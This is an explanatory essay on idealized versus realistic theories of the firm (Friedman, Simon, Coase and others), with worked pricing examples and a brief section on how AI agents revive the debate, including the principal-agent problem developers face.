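# Realistic and idealized theories in social science, and their use in reasoning about firms and AI

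## Idealized and realistic theories of the firm

Economists often explain what people and companies do by working out what a perfectly informed, perfectly rational decision-maker would do in their place, though they know that no such decision-maker exists. Other social scientists, and many economists, prefer to start with the limited information and reasoning ability that real people have. Much of this old disagreement has been about business firms: how they set prices, why they exist, and whether it matters that managers do not make decisions the way textbooks describe.

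The idealized agent, an imagined decision-maker, is often called economic man, and economists have made him more capable over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, John Stuart Mill described him in 1844 as a person seeking the most for himself. William Jevons expressed the idea mathematically in 1871, and Frank Knight added perfect foresight in 1921. In the 1940s Paul Samuelson, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shifted attention from how people reason to what they choose. Economists could then call someone rational because their choices fitted a pattern, without claiming anything about the thinking behind them.

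### Abstraction and idealization

Abstraction means leaving a feature of the world out of a theory without saying anything false about it. For example, a theory of how a bakery prices its bread leaves out the color of the awning. Idealization goes further, because the theorist knowingly assumes something false for the sake of the theory. An economist does this by supposing that every customer knows the price of bread in every shop in town.

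The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, uses "idealization" more narrowly, for assumptions that push some quantity to an extreme, such as zero friction or an infinitely large population. Mäki also separates idealizations from mistakes. Scientists drop a mistaken hypothesis when they discover that it is false, but they know from the start that an idealization is false, so if they drop it, they do so for another reason. Physicists constantly use idealizations, such as frictionless planes and planets that are single points. In *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*, Mäki recalls being baffled as an economics student by assumptions such as perfect competition. Mäki later concluded that if such falsehoods are acceptable in physics, their falsity alone cannot be what is wrong with economics.

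Abstraction and idealization are easier to distinguish in definitions than in practice. A theory of trade that doesn't mention lawyers' fees merely omits them. But if an economist deduces from it that two neighbors will always strike a bargain when both could gain, the conclusion holds only if bargaining is free, or nearly so. The economist is then assuming that the fees are negligible.

### What the idealized agent can do

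Theories of this kind rely mainly on four assumed capacities: consistent preferences, full information, unlimited ability to calculate, and the power to bargain and enforce agreements at no cost.

An agent with consistent preferences can compare any two outcomes, and its rankings never run in a circle: if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it prefers tea to water. Two further conditions concern gambles. If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. And if it prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent who meets all these conditions ranks gambles by a single number,

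V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the x's are the possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities, and u(x) is the agent's own score for each outcome. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximizer. If the score is simply money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and the gamble is worth nothing.

Real people meet these conditions only in part. Psychologists long reported that people have circular preferences, but many of their experiments compared choices made at different times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people who change their minds are not being inconsistent. The condition on mixing gambles has held up less well as a description of how people choose. Nobody has a settled ranking of every possible outcome, and firms face the further difficulty that they consist of several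 people, who may want different things.

Full information is even less attainable, and no person or firm has ever met the classical theory's requirements for it. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described these requirements in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The decision-maker must know every available alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, and be certain how it will value those consequences, both now and in the future.

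The theory assumes that agents can calculate without limit, which no person, firm or computer can do. This is separate from assuming that they have full information. In chess, both players know the rules and can see the whole board, but Simon pointed out that working the game through to the end would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Taken strictly, the theory also requires the agent to know everything that follows logically from what it already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage saw that this is absurd, because someone offered a bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

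Free bargaining and enforcement is the easiest of the four to overlook. In *The Institutional Structure of Production*, the economist Ronald Coase (1991) wrote that standard economic theory assumes making and carrying out a deal costs nothing. No one can make and carry out deals for free either, though the costs are sometimes small.

### A textbook firm sets a price

Take a firm that is the only seller of some product. If it charges a price P, customers buy

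Q = 100 − 2P

units. Each unit costs 10 to make, however many the firm makes. Profit is the margin on each unit times the number sold:

Profit = (P − 10)(100 − 2P) = −2P² + 120P − 1,000.

If the firm raises its price, it earns more on each sale but loses some sales. Profit is greatest where these effects balance, at the price where the slope of the profit curve, −4P + 120, equals zero. That price is 30. The firm then sells 40 units, makes 20 on each, and earns a profit of 800.

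| Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 600 |
| 25 | 50 | 750 |
| 30 | 40 | 800 |
| 35 | 30 | 750 |
| 40 | 20 | 600 |

An economics student can do this in a minute, because the exercise supplies everything that a manager would have to find out. To be sure that 30 is the right price, a manager would have to know:

- how many units customers would buy at every price, including prices the firm has never charged;
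- that those numbers will hold while the price is in force, whatever happens to tastes, incomes and rival products;
- what one more unit really costs, when the accounts may show only an average with the rent mixed in;
- that the owners want the most profit now, rather than more customers next year;
- that suppliers will deliver at the agreed cost and staff will charge the price that the manager sets.

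The arithmetic is the easy part, but only because there is a single product. If a grocer sells 1,000 products and the price of each might affect the sales of all the others, the grocer has about a million such effects to estimate.

A large error about demand can cost the firm fairly little. Suppose the manager overrates the product and believes that customers will buy 120 − 2P units. The best price on that belief is 35. The manager expects to sell 50 units but sells 30, and the firm earns 750 instead of the maximum 800. In general, this firm earns 800 − 2(P − 30)², so a price that is off by 2 costs it only 8, or 1 percent of the maximum profit. The textbook answer has what might be called stability near the limit, meaning that it stays roughly true when its assumptions are only roughly true. Not every idealized result has this stability, and much of the dispute is about which ones do.

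### Transaction costs, principals and agents, bounded rationality

Economists have names for the main ways in which real firms depart from this picture.

Transaction costs are the costs of finding a trading partner, discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up a contract, inspecting the goods and settling disputes. These costs can prevent a trade entirely, rather than just reduce its size. If a trade would make two people better off by a total of 3 but costs 4 to arrange, they will not trade at all. Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because of these costs, since managers can direct work inside a company that would otherwise need a separate bargain for each task. The pricing example includes all of these costs in the number 10 without showing them separately.

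A principal delegates a task to an agent, a person or system with knowledge or interests of its own. Employers delegate to employees in this way, and clients to lawyers. In *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) names two difficulties with this arrangement. The principal and the agent want different things, and the principal can measure the agent's performance only imperfectly. Suppose the owner of the textbook firm pays the manager a commission on sales revenue. The manager charges 25 instead of 30, because revenue is highest at 25. Revenue rises from 1,200 to 1,250, but profit before the commission falls from 800 to 750.

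If the manager does not mind risk, the owner can rent the business to the manager for a flat 700 and let the manager keep whatever is left. The manager then does best with a price of 30. A manager who does mind risk will be reluctant to sign, because the rent is still due in a bad year. Holmström's general answer for such cases is a compromise between strong incentives and protection from risk.

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, time and calculating power. Simon coined the term and gave the best-known account of how people manage under those limits, naming it satisficing. People who satisfice look through their options until they find one that is good enough, then stop. For example, a manager who would be content with a profit of 700 might start at a price of 20 and raise it by 1 each month. Profit rises from 600 to 638, then 672, then 702, and the manager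 stops at 23. The manager doesn't need to know the demand curve or do any algebra, but the firm ends up with a price of 23 instead of the 30 predicted by the theory.

### The question in dispute

Does a conclusion about agents with these four capacities tell us anything about people and firms who lack them?

Suppose the unit cost rises from 10 to 14. For this firm the best price is always midway between the unit cost and 50, the price at which sales stop, so it rises from 30 to 32. Now suppose the real manager has never drawn a demand curve and charges three times the unit cost. This habit gave the textbook price of 30 when the cost was 10, but it gives 42 now that the cost is 14. At that price the firm sells 16 units and earns 448, instead of the 648 it could have earned at 32.

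Some economists would judge the theory only by its predictions, a position classically defended in Milton Friedman's 1953 essay. On this view, the manager's reasoning does not matter as long as prices move roughly as the theory predicts. The economist makes only the "as-if" claim that managers behave as though they had solved the equation. The response of prices to a rise in cost is then a fair test, and the theory fails it if most firms set prices by tripling their costs.

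Coase and Simon wanted economists to start from how people and firms actually make decisions. Someone who had asked this manager about pricing would have known about the tripling and could have forecast 42 before the cost went up.

Others, including Mäki, defend idealization as useful for particular purposes. One is to isolate a single cause. By assuming everything else away, the example shows how much the loss of customers restrains even a seller with no rivals. Another is to provide a benchmark for real cases, so that any departures from it can be identified and explained. Here the departure is the gap between 32 and 42, and the manager's habit explains it.

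The three camps would therefore interpret the same evidence differently. A survey in which no manager had heard of a demand curve would matter a lot to Simon and hardly at all to Friedman. Someone using the theory as a benchmark would next want to know how far actual prices were from the ideal ones.

### Why AI has revived it

Some assumptions that everyone agreed were false may soon become true, or nearly true. For example, a constant unit cost of 10 requires that the firm can always add another worker as good as the last. Firms that employ people cannot count on this, because they have to find and train recruits, and no two are alike. But a company that runs an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction) can start an exact copy of it.

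Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether economists' models of humans will predict how artificial agents behave. They suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth in human firms, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, may not hold back firms run by AI. They caution against simply relabeling the old models, even though the textbook agent obviously resembles a system trained to achieve an objective. Developers face a new form of the principal-agent problem, because they cannot specify everything they want, just as the parties to a contract cannot provide for every circumstance. They therefore cannot be sure what objective a trained system is pursuing.

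Copying a manager does not supply the missing information either. A person or system still has to find out how many units would sell at 30. Copying can even make ignorance more harmful because, as Hadfield and Koh warn, copies may share mistakes. If a hundred human managers misjudge demand in different directions, their prices may still average close to 30, but a hundred copies of one AI manager that overrates the product in the way described earlier would all charge 35.

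## The case for judging a theory only by its predictions

In 1936 some economists at Oxford set up a research group to ask businessmen how they ran their firms. They sent out questionnaires, then invited the businessmen to Oxford to discuss the answers. In 1939 two of the economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, published what they had learned about prices. They had 38 respondents: 33 manufacturers, 3 retailers and 2 builders, according to *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing* (Kishore, 2020).

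Most of these men set prices by a rule of thumb. According to the summary in *Average-cost pricing* (Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu, 2015), they worked out the full cost of a unit, including its share of fixed expenses such as rent, and added a margin. This was nothing like the textbook calculation, and Hall and Hitch concluded that economists had reason to doubt that firms maximize profit.

The rule can give different prices from the theory. Suppose the textbook firm also pays a rent of 200. The rent doesn't depend on how much the firm sells, so the best price stays at 30. A manager who prices at full cost and expects to sell 40 units adds 5 of rent to the cost of each, gets a full cost of 15, and doubles it, which also gives 30. But if the landlord raises the rent to 400, the manager's full cost becomes 20 and the price rises to 40, while the textbook price is still 30. At 40, the firm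 sells 20 units and earns 600 before rent instead of 800.

In 1946 Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, published similar evidence about hiring. In textbook theory, a firm employs fewer people when wages rise. Lester asked 58 firms in the American South what determined how many people they employed. They named present and expected sales, and did not report wages or profits as important. If that was right, a higher minimum wage would eliminate few jobs.

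In *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) looked back on the dispute that followed, in which he had been Lester's main opponent. In the original exchange, he had objected that businessmen and economists use words differently and that questionnaires are a poor way to learn about decisions. He also argued that the theory is about how firms respond to changes, so how they had arrived at their present prices did not matter much.

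People mostly remember Machlup's analogy with a driver overtaking a truck. A theorist could describe the maneuver as a calculation from the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the car's acceleration. The driver just judges the situation and goes. In 1967 Machlup added that the theory was never meant to forecast what any one driver would do. It predicts that traffic will slow down in fog, but not whether Mr. X will, and it works only if there are many cars on the road. With only a few cars, somebody would have to study the drivers. This is a large concession, because the textbook firm has no rivals at all. Machlup himself noted that the alternatives to the standard theory were aimed mainly at industries with few firms, and he called the dispute a draw.

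### Friedman's argument

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, thought that most of this criticism missed the point. He held that the purpose of a theory is to predict things that nobody has yet observed. These can include past events, since an economist can predict what the records of an old tax increase will show before opening them. He thought economists should reject a theory if its predictions fail often, or more often than those of a rival theory. A theory whose predictions succeed has survived the test but has not been proved.

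Friedman then argued that an important theory must have false assumptions. A theory is important if it explains a lot with a little, which it can do only by picking out a few factors and ignoring everything else. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the color of every trader's eyes. Friedman conceded that critics don't want such a theory and ask only for less unrealistic assumptions. But they can know that a theory may ignore the traders' eye color and not their costs only because leaving out costs makes the predictions worse. So he thought the critics were relying on the test of prediction themselves. His conclusion, which people have argued about ever since, was that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions." He warned in a footnote that false assumptions do not make a theory significant.

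Friedman's example from physics is the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt². The formula assumes zero air pressure, but a heavy ball dropped from a roof takes almost exactly the time it gives, even though the actual pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch. A feather takes far longer. Friedman thought that the question of whether 15 is close enough to zero has no answer on its own. Physicists can find out which objects, dropped from which heights, fall as the formula predicts, and he counted that information as part of the theory.

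He next proposed that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, knew the relevant physics and could move to any free spot. This implies that leaves should usually be denser on the south side, and they are. Leaves don't know physics, but the hypothesis is only about where they grow. Similarly, one could predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player calculates the angles with complicated formulas. Players don't actually do this, but someone whose shots were very different from the calculated ones would not be an expert.

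Friedman then turned to firms, writing that they behave as if they knew their costs and demand and chose whatever brought the highest expected return. A manager who has never heard of a demand curve does not refute this, because the claim is only about how firms behave. Friedman believed it partly because he thought firms whose behavior was far from profitable would not last, an argument that needs its own evidence.

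He thought an assumption could work for one question and fail for another. To predict how a lasting increase in the cigarette tax would affect retail prices, he would treat the cigarette companies as perfect competitors, meaning firms too small to influence the market price. But the same assumption would have given the wrong answer about price controls in the Second World War. Perfect competitors produce less when costs rise and the legal price stays fixed, but the cigarette companies produced much more.

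### What managers say and what they do

Friedman compared asking businessmen how they make decisions to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. They may believe their answers, but they are in no special position to know. A billiard player asked how he chooses a shot may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot before taking it. Friedman thought a businessman's remark that he prices at average cost was about as helpful as the billiard player's answer.

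This point is strong, as the textbook firm shows. Suppose two managers both say in a survey that they charge three times cost. When the cost rises, both raise the price to three times the new cost. The first manager leaves it there. The second sees sales drop and cuts the price until profit stops rising. Both gave the same survey answer, but only the second behaves as the theory predicts.

A similar argument helped to end the quarrel in the United States. At a conference in 1952 the economist Richard Heflebower argued that the margins businessmen add to their costs depend on demand, and that full-cost pricing could therefore fit the standard theory. Altomonte and colleagues found evidence of both full-cost pricing and the influence of demand in a survey of more than 14,000 European firms. Roughly three quarters of those that set their own prices said they added a margin to total cost, but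 firms also named customers' response to price among the main influences on its size.

Friedman's evidence for his own side was less convincing. He said that the best support for profit maximization came from its countless applications to particular problems, but admitted that this record was scattered and very hard to document. He also took economists' continued use of the theory as a sign of its worth, though economists may also keep a theory out of habit. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, points out that Friedman attacked Edward Chamberlin's rival theory of monopolistic competition partly because its supporters wanted realistic assumptions. Friedman did not show that Chamberlin's theory predicted worse.

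### Which assumptions may be false

In 1963 Paul Samuelson called Friedman's position the "F-twist" and argued that it was a logical mistake. He reasoned that a theory implies its own assumptions, so if all its consequences are true, its assumptions must be true too. If only some of its consequences are true, economists should keep the part of the theory that implies those and drop the rest.

The manager who always charges three times the cost illustrates the objection. The theory predicts this manager's price correctly when the cost is 10 but not when it is 14. An economist who had seen the firm only at a cost of 10 would have evidence for the price of 30, but none that the manager maximizes profit.

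Friedman's defenders can reply that he asked people to believe only the consequences that concern the phenomena the theory was meant to explain. Samuelson's standard is also hard to meet, since his own famous work on international trade assumes that transport is free. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, took a milder position, treating false assumptions as a serious drawback that economists can sometimes tolerate.

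The philosopher Ernest Nagel, also writing in 1963, thought that Friedman had confused several meanings of "unrealistic". A statement may be unrealistic only because it is incomplete. The textbook omits the manager's age, for example, and no theory could mention everything. A statement may also describe a pure case that is never quite found in nature, such as a unit cost that stays at exactly 10 at every level of output. Or it may be simply false, like the claim that this manager knows how many units would sell at every price. Friedman's examples show that the first two kinds are harmless, but not that a theory can rest on a false statement without being worse for it.

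Alan Musgrave, another philosopher, asked in 1981 what economists are claiming when they make an assumption. Sometimes they mean that a factor is too small to matter, which Musgrave called a negligibility assumption. Suppose the textbook ignores the cost of sending bills, which is really 0.20 a unit. The best price is then 30.10 instead of 30. The claim that the cost of billing is negligible is true, even though billing is not free.

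A domain assumption says where the theory applies. If "the firm is the only seller" means the theory covers only firms without rivals, the less realistic the assumption, the fewer firms the theory covers. This is the opposite of what Friedman's slogan suggests. A heuristic assumption is a first step that the economist intends to correct. The textbook might start with a constant unit cost and later let each extra unit cost 0.25 more than the one before, which moves the best price from 30 to 34. Nobody should test the price of 30 against a real firm before the economist makes that correction.

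Musgrave objected that economists use the same words for all of these claims. If the theory fails for a firm with rivals, its defender can say it was only ever about firms without rivals, and it is easy to miss how many fewer firms the theory now covers.

Whether a factor is negligible also depends on what one wants to predict. The manager who overestimated demand charged 35 instead of 30, but lost only 50 of a possible 800 in profit. An economist could nearly ignore this mistake when forecasting the firm's profit, but not when forecasting its price.

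### Instrumentalist, realist or Weberian

Philosophers still disagree about what Friedman meant, and he made a policy of not replying to his critics. Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, gives the usual reading, that the essay is narrowly instrumentalist. An instrumentalist treats a theory as a tool for prediction and does not ask whether it is true.

Mäki thinks Friedman's essay contains too many conflicting ideas to support any single reading, and he openly rewrites it as a realist essay. Friedman did say that assumptions should be good enough approximations for the purpose at hand. In Mäki's version, successful predictions are indirect evidence that a theory has picked out the causes that matter and that the factors it leaves out are negligible. He rejects the idea that unrealism is a virtue in itself. If it were, economists could improve their theories by assuming that businessmen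 try to lose as much money as possible.

*Revisiting Friedman's “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2021) traces the essay to the sociologist Max Weber, who used "ideal types", deliberately one-sided pictures, such as a perfectly free market, that a researcher compares with real cases. Friedman uses the term, and in the 1930s he attended a seminar on Weber given by the economist Frank Knight. *Friedman's instrumentalism in F53. A Weberian reading* (Galbács, 2019) accepts that the language is Weber's but argues that Friedman dropped the connection Weber had kept between assumptions and the real properties of things.

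Hoyningen-Huene's paper is most useful for distinguishing two kinds of false assumption, which Friedman never did. Some simplify a real factor, and scientists can correct them gradually, as when they add air resistance to the formula for a falling ball. Others replace a real factor with something of a different kind. For example, the billiard player's formulas replace practice and a good eye, and no series of small corrections will turn one into the other. Using the formulas requires a separate argument that they lead to the same shots as the player's skill.

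The textbook model of the firm makes both kinds of assumption. Its constant unit cost is a simplification, but its manager, who solves an equation, is a replacement for whatever the real manager does. There is a good argument that the result will be the same if the real manager cuts prices until profit stops rising, but no such argument if the real manager always sets the price at three times the cost.

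### Friedman against market socialism

In 1947, six years before the essay, Friedman himself criticized a theory for taking too little account of real institutions. He was reviewing *The Economics of Control*, in which the economist Abba Lerner set out rules for managers in an economy with a large state sector. Lerner wanted them to expand output until the price equaled the cost of producing one more unit. For the textbook firm, this means a price of 10 and sales of 80. Friedman complained that Lerner had moved almost directly from the mathematical conditions for an ideal outcome to recommendations, and had neglected the problem of getting real administrators to carry them out. For instance, a manager whose cost was really 10 could report 14, and someone would have to find out the true figure.

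Friedman seems to have allowed himself an objection that he later denied to others. One defense is that he was predicting that Lerner's rules would not produce the results Lerner expected. Another is that the two theories served different purposes. An economist who only wants to forecast a price may not care how managers think, but Lerner's managers had to follow his instructions.

Both replies seem fair, but they concede a good deal. Friedman had no record of failed predictions from an economy run on Lerner's rules, so he had to rely on what he knew about administrators, information and incentives. The critics of profit maximization wanted to use the same kind of evidence.

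### Situations that have not yet occurred

Economists face the same difficulty whenever they are asked about a new law, a new kind of firm or an untried tax. They cannot check their predictions until it is too late for the check to be useful.

Friedman's partial answer was that we have some reason to trust a theory in a new case if it has succeeded with related phenomena or shares its assumptions with other successful theories. The strength of that reason depends on how closely related the cases are, which he admitted is a matter of judgment. He wrote that people would doubtless have recognized in advance that cigarette companies would not act like perfect competitors under wartime price controls. They could not have based that judgment on the prediction's failure, which had not happened yet. But they could have based it on knowledge of the companies, since Friedman's own explanation was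 that each company wanted to protect its brand and market share.

Hausman compares assessing a theory to buying a used car. A buyer who knew how the car would run on every future trip would not need to look at the engine. But a test drive covers only a few miles, so a sensible buyer also looks under the hood. A theory's assumptions are worth inspecting for the same reason, especially when someone wants to use the theory in conditions where nobody has tried it.

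Suppose the textbook firm's cost has been 10 for ten years, and the government now announces a tax on each unit. Ten years of correct predictions cannot show whether the manager maximizes profit or charges three times the cost, because both theories predicted the same price. Asking the manager might show which theory is right, but the answer would be better evidence about the price in the first month than about the price a year later, when the manager has seen how the price increase affects sales.

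## The case for starting from how people and firms actually decide

Other economists thought that a theory of the firm should begin with what managers know and do. One of the first was Ronald Coase, who in 1931 was a commerce student in London with a scholarship to study American industry for a year. His teacher, Arnold Plant, held that competition and prices coordinate an economy without any planning, and many Western economists thought that Lenin's idea of running Russia as one big factory was impossible. But the West had some extremely large factories, and managers planned what went on inside them. Coase wanted to explain this, and in his Nobel lecture he recalled that he had found the answer by the summer of 1932, when he was 21.

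### Why firms exist and what limits them

The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson had proposed asking whether any set of assumptions in economics is tractable, meaning that economists can work with it, and whether it corresponds with the real world. She thought that usually one set was tractable and another realistic. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, set out to find a definition of the firm that was both tractable and realistic.

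Coase began with a worker who moves from one department to another because someone tells him to. In price theory, workers move because the pay is better elsewhere. Coase thought firms were distinguished by their use of orders in place of prices. He then had to explain why anyone would give orders if prices could direct workers instead.

His answer was transaction costs. One long contract is cheaper than many short ones, but a buyer cannot know today exactly what he will want done next year. The two sides therefore agree on general terms, and the buyer settles the details later. Employment is the main example, since an employee agrees to follow instructions, within limits, in return for a wage. In 1951 Simon worked out the conditions under which this suits both sides. For example, an employer who hires a secretary doesn't yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary doesn't much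 mind which ones.

Coase tested other explanations for why firms exist against what he knew of people. If the reason were that workers like taking orders, they would accept lower pay to have a boss, but he thought most would rather be their own master. If it were that some people like giving orders, those people would pay to be bosses, but most bosses are paid to do the job.

He also had to explain why one big firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm grows, each extra task may cost more to manage, and the person in charge may make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. The firm may also have to pay more for workers or supplies. It therefore expands until managing one more task would cost as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm.

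Suppose a firm pays 5.20 in transaction costs for each task it buys. Managing the first task in-house costs 1, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. The firm does five tasks and buys the rest. If the telephone halves the cost of managing, the firm does ten. If it instead cuts the transaction cost of buying to 3.20, the firm does only three. Coase noted that most inventions change both costs, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which cost falls more.

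Coase was realistic about what a firm is, but much less realistic about how its owner thinks. The owner in his paper compares costs at the margin, as the textbook manager does, though Coase supposed that businessmen find the balance between these costs by constantly experimenting.

### Blackboard economics

Coase later called the study of a system that "lives in the minds of economists but not on earth" "blackboard economics". Economists wrote about firms without looking inside them, and about exchange as if it were two people trading nuts for berries at the edge of a forest. Even the stock exchange, their favorite example of a nearly perfect market, has detailed rules about what members may trade, when they may trade and how they must settle. Coase thought traders could not make deals so quickly without those rules.

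Coase also doubted the cost figures. La Vie des idées (2018) explains that he considered cost subjective, because it depends on the alternatives the producer has in mind. Suppose the textbook manager could use the same machine to make something else that would earn 4 for every unit of the present product given up. The accounts still show a unit cost of 10. A manager who sees this opportunity will treat the cost as 14 and charge 32, while an economist who has only the accounts will predict a price of 30.

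In 1981 Coase argued directly against Friedman in a lecture called "How Should Economists Choose?" In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2012) reprints, he said that a theory is also "a base for thinking", unlike a bus timetable, which people want only for its accuracy. If he had to choose, he would take a theory that gives insight into how the system works but predicts badly over one that predicts well but gives little insight.

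This is hard to accept as it stands, because a theory that predicts badly may give only a feeling of insight. Coase's own theory of the firm is less open to this objection, since economists can check it in other ways. For example, he expected a sales tax to make firms larger, because the tax applies to what firms buy from each other but not to what they do for themselves.

His other argument was that Friedman's essay, if it was a description of how economists choose theories, was wrong. In the 1930s economists had taken up Keynes's theory of employment and the new theories of imperfect competition within a few years, long before anyone could have tested the predictions.

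Coase wanted detailed case studies that would improve theory, not replace it. In 1984 he wrote that the American institutionalists, an earlier group of realists, had left behind only "a mass of descriptive material waiting for a theory, or a fire". But according to a remembrance published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, economists have mostly kept theorizing at the blackboard.

### Setting a target and searching

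Herbert Simon's realism started with a study of Milwaukee's recreation program in the mid-1930s. The school board and the public works department managed the program together. The heads of the two bodies agreed about its aims but kept quarreling over how much to spend on maintaining playgrounds and how much on supervising play. Simon had learned from economics books that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody could measure that. One saw a playground as a green space in a gray city, and the other as a place where adults help children play.

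Simon wanted a theory of how people choose when they cannot do the textbook calculation. He proposed satisficing, in which people stop at the first option that meets a target. They raise the target if the search goes unusually well and lower it if the search goes badly.

Suppose someone selling a house hopes for €300,000 and gets one offer a week. The seller lowers the target by €5,000 after every week without a sale.

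| Week | Target (€ thousand) | Offer (€ thousand) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 270 | Refuse |
| 2 | 295 | 285 | Refuse |
| 3 | 290 | 278 | Refuse |
| 4 | 285 | 290 | Accept |

To choose the best target, the seller would need to know what offers to expect. Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 260 and 310, and each week of waiting costs 1 (again in thousands). If the seller will accept nothing below M, the chance that the next offer beats M is (310 − M)/50, and an offer that does so beats it by (310 − M)/2 on average. The best M makes the expected gain from one more week equal to its cost:

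(310 − M)²/100 = 1.

The best M is 300, so the seller should have refused 290. If waiting cost 4 a week, the best M would be 290, and the seller would have been right to accept.

In 1956, Simon himself had used the sale of a house to show that economists can treat a search as a maximizing problem. The economist George Stigler did the same in 1961 for buying a used car. But Simon thought this made the realism problem worse, because the seller now has to know the range of offers and the cost of waiting, and work out whether to estimate them more precisely. He allowed that targets might eventually adjust until satisficing gave the same result as the best possible search. The difference is that a real seller can follow the satisficing steps in the table.

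### Simon's answer to Friedman

At a meeting of the American Economic Association in 1962, Simon joined a discussion of Friedman's essay. His remarks, which appeared in 1963 and later in an anthology as *Testability and Approximation* (2007), divide the theory into three claims:

- X: businessmen want to make as much profit as possible.
- Y: they can and do work out how to make it.
- Z: prices and quantities are at the levels that bring the most profit.

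Friedman held that two assumptions about businessmen may be false, that they want to maximize profits and that they can and do calculate how, as long as market prices and quantities are in fact the ones that maximize firms' profits. Simon replied that nobody had ever observed that they are. To see whether a real firm charges the most profitable price, an economist would have to know that price, and economists are no better at finding it than firms are. Any confidence that prices and quantities maximize profits therefore has to come from what we know about businessmen, and most of the evidence was against the assumption that they make the necessary calculations. Simon wanted economists to replace both assumptions with true ones and build a new theory of markets on them.

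Simon's argument counts against direct tests of Z, but economists can also test Z indirectly, by looking at how prices change. The easiest predictions of this kind are weak, because prices rise with costs whether managers maximize profit or simply charge three times their costs. To tell these cases apart, an economist has to predict how much prices will rise, which requires good information about demand.

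Simon also answered Friedman's example of the falling ball. In his view, Galileo was interested in vacuums because real conditions are sometimes close to them. Simon proposed a "principle of continuity of approximation": if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be roughly right. The textbook firm has this stability near the limit, since a price slightly off 30 costs it very little profit. Simon regarded false assumptions as a necessary evil that this principle makes tolerable. In his Nobel lecture, he added that nobody should use the formula for a vacuum to predict how a heavy body sinks in molasses.

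He also thought economists were using the wrong statistical test. With enough data, a statistician could show that the average price is 30.10 and that the difference from 30 is not due to chance. An economist needs to know whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Some economic results fail when an assumption behind them is only nearly true, so economists have to check each result separately. Suppose two shops sell the textbook product, and each pays 10 a unit for it. If customers know both prices, the shops undercut each other until the price is 10. Now suppose that a customer in one shop has to spend 0.10 to learn the other shop's price. If both shops charge 10, either can raise its price to 10.05 without losing anyone, because looking elsewhere costs more than it could save. The other shop can do the same, and both have a reason to keep raising their prices until they reach 30,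 the price that a single seller would choose. Peter Diamond published this result in 1971. It holds however small the cost of looking is, provided every customer has to pay it, so a model that assumes information is free can predict a price that is 20 too low even when that assumption is almost exactly true.

Simon advised economists to replace the perfectly rational agent with various more realistic ones and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, they should be wary of basing policy on that conclusion until they know which account of behavior is correct.

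### Firms as bundles of routines

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, applied these ideas to whole companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their theory, a firm is a group of people who have different goals and rely on routines to work together. The sales department, for example, wants low prices while the accountants want wide margins. Managers never fully resolve these conflicts, so they deal with one target at a time. They avoid forecasting where they can and react to what has just happened. They look for new ideas mainly when they miss a target, and they adjust their targets with experience.

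Simon had some evidence that departments interpret the same situation differently. He and a colleague looked at how executives interpreted a case about a company in trouble. Sales and accounting executives tended to identify a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organization.

A firm that searches only when it misses a target will have what Cyert and March called organizational slack, resources that it could save or use better. Suppose the textbook firm could cut its unit cost from 10 to 9, but its profit is 800 and its target is 700, so nobody looks for savings. Then demand falls, and at a price of 30 the firm sells 30 units instead of 40. Its profit drops to 600, so managers look for savings and find this one, which raises profit to 630. A firm that maximized profit would already have made the saving. The theory therefore predicts that in bad years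 firms will find savings that they could have made in good years.

Cyert and March also built a computer model of two competing firms. *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* describes it as arguably the first computer model to put ideas about organizations into a substantial theory. An earlier version, from 1959, produced histories resembling the rivalry between the two main American makers of tin cans. The resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because the modelers knew that history when they chose the rules and starting values. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* used the model in a more controlled way. It gave two otherwise identical firms different versions of one routine and compared their profits, prices and market shares.

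Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter extended the approach to whole industries, most fully in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Each firm in their models keeps its method of production while profits are satisfactory. When they are not, it tries a similar method or copies another firm. Profitable firms grow and the rest shrink. They compared one of these simulations with the American data for 1909 to 1949 that Robert Solow had used in a famous study of economic growth. In both, output per worker, capital per worker and wages rose in roughly the same way, though none of the simulated firms maximized anything. This shows that growth of this kind is poor evidence that firms maximize, though it was not a forecast, because Nelson and Winter already had the data.

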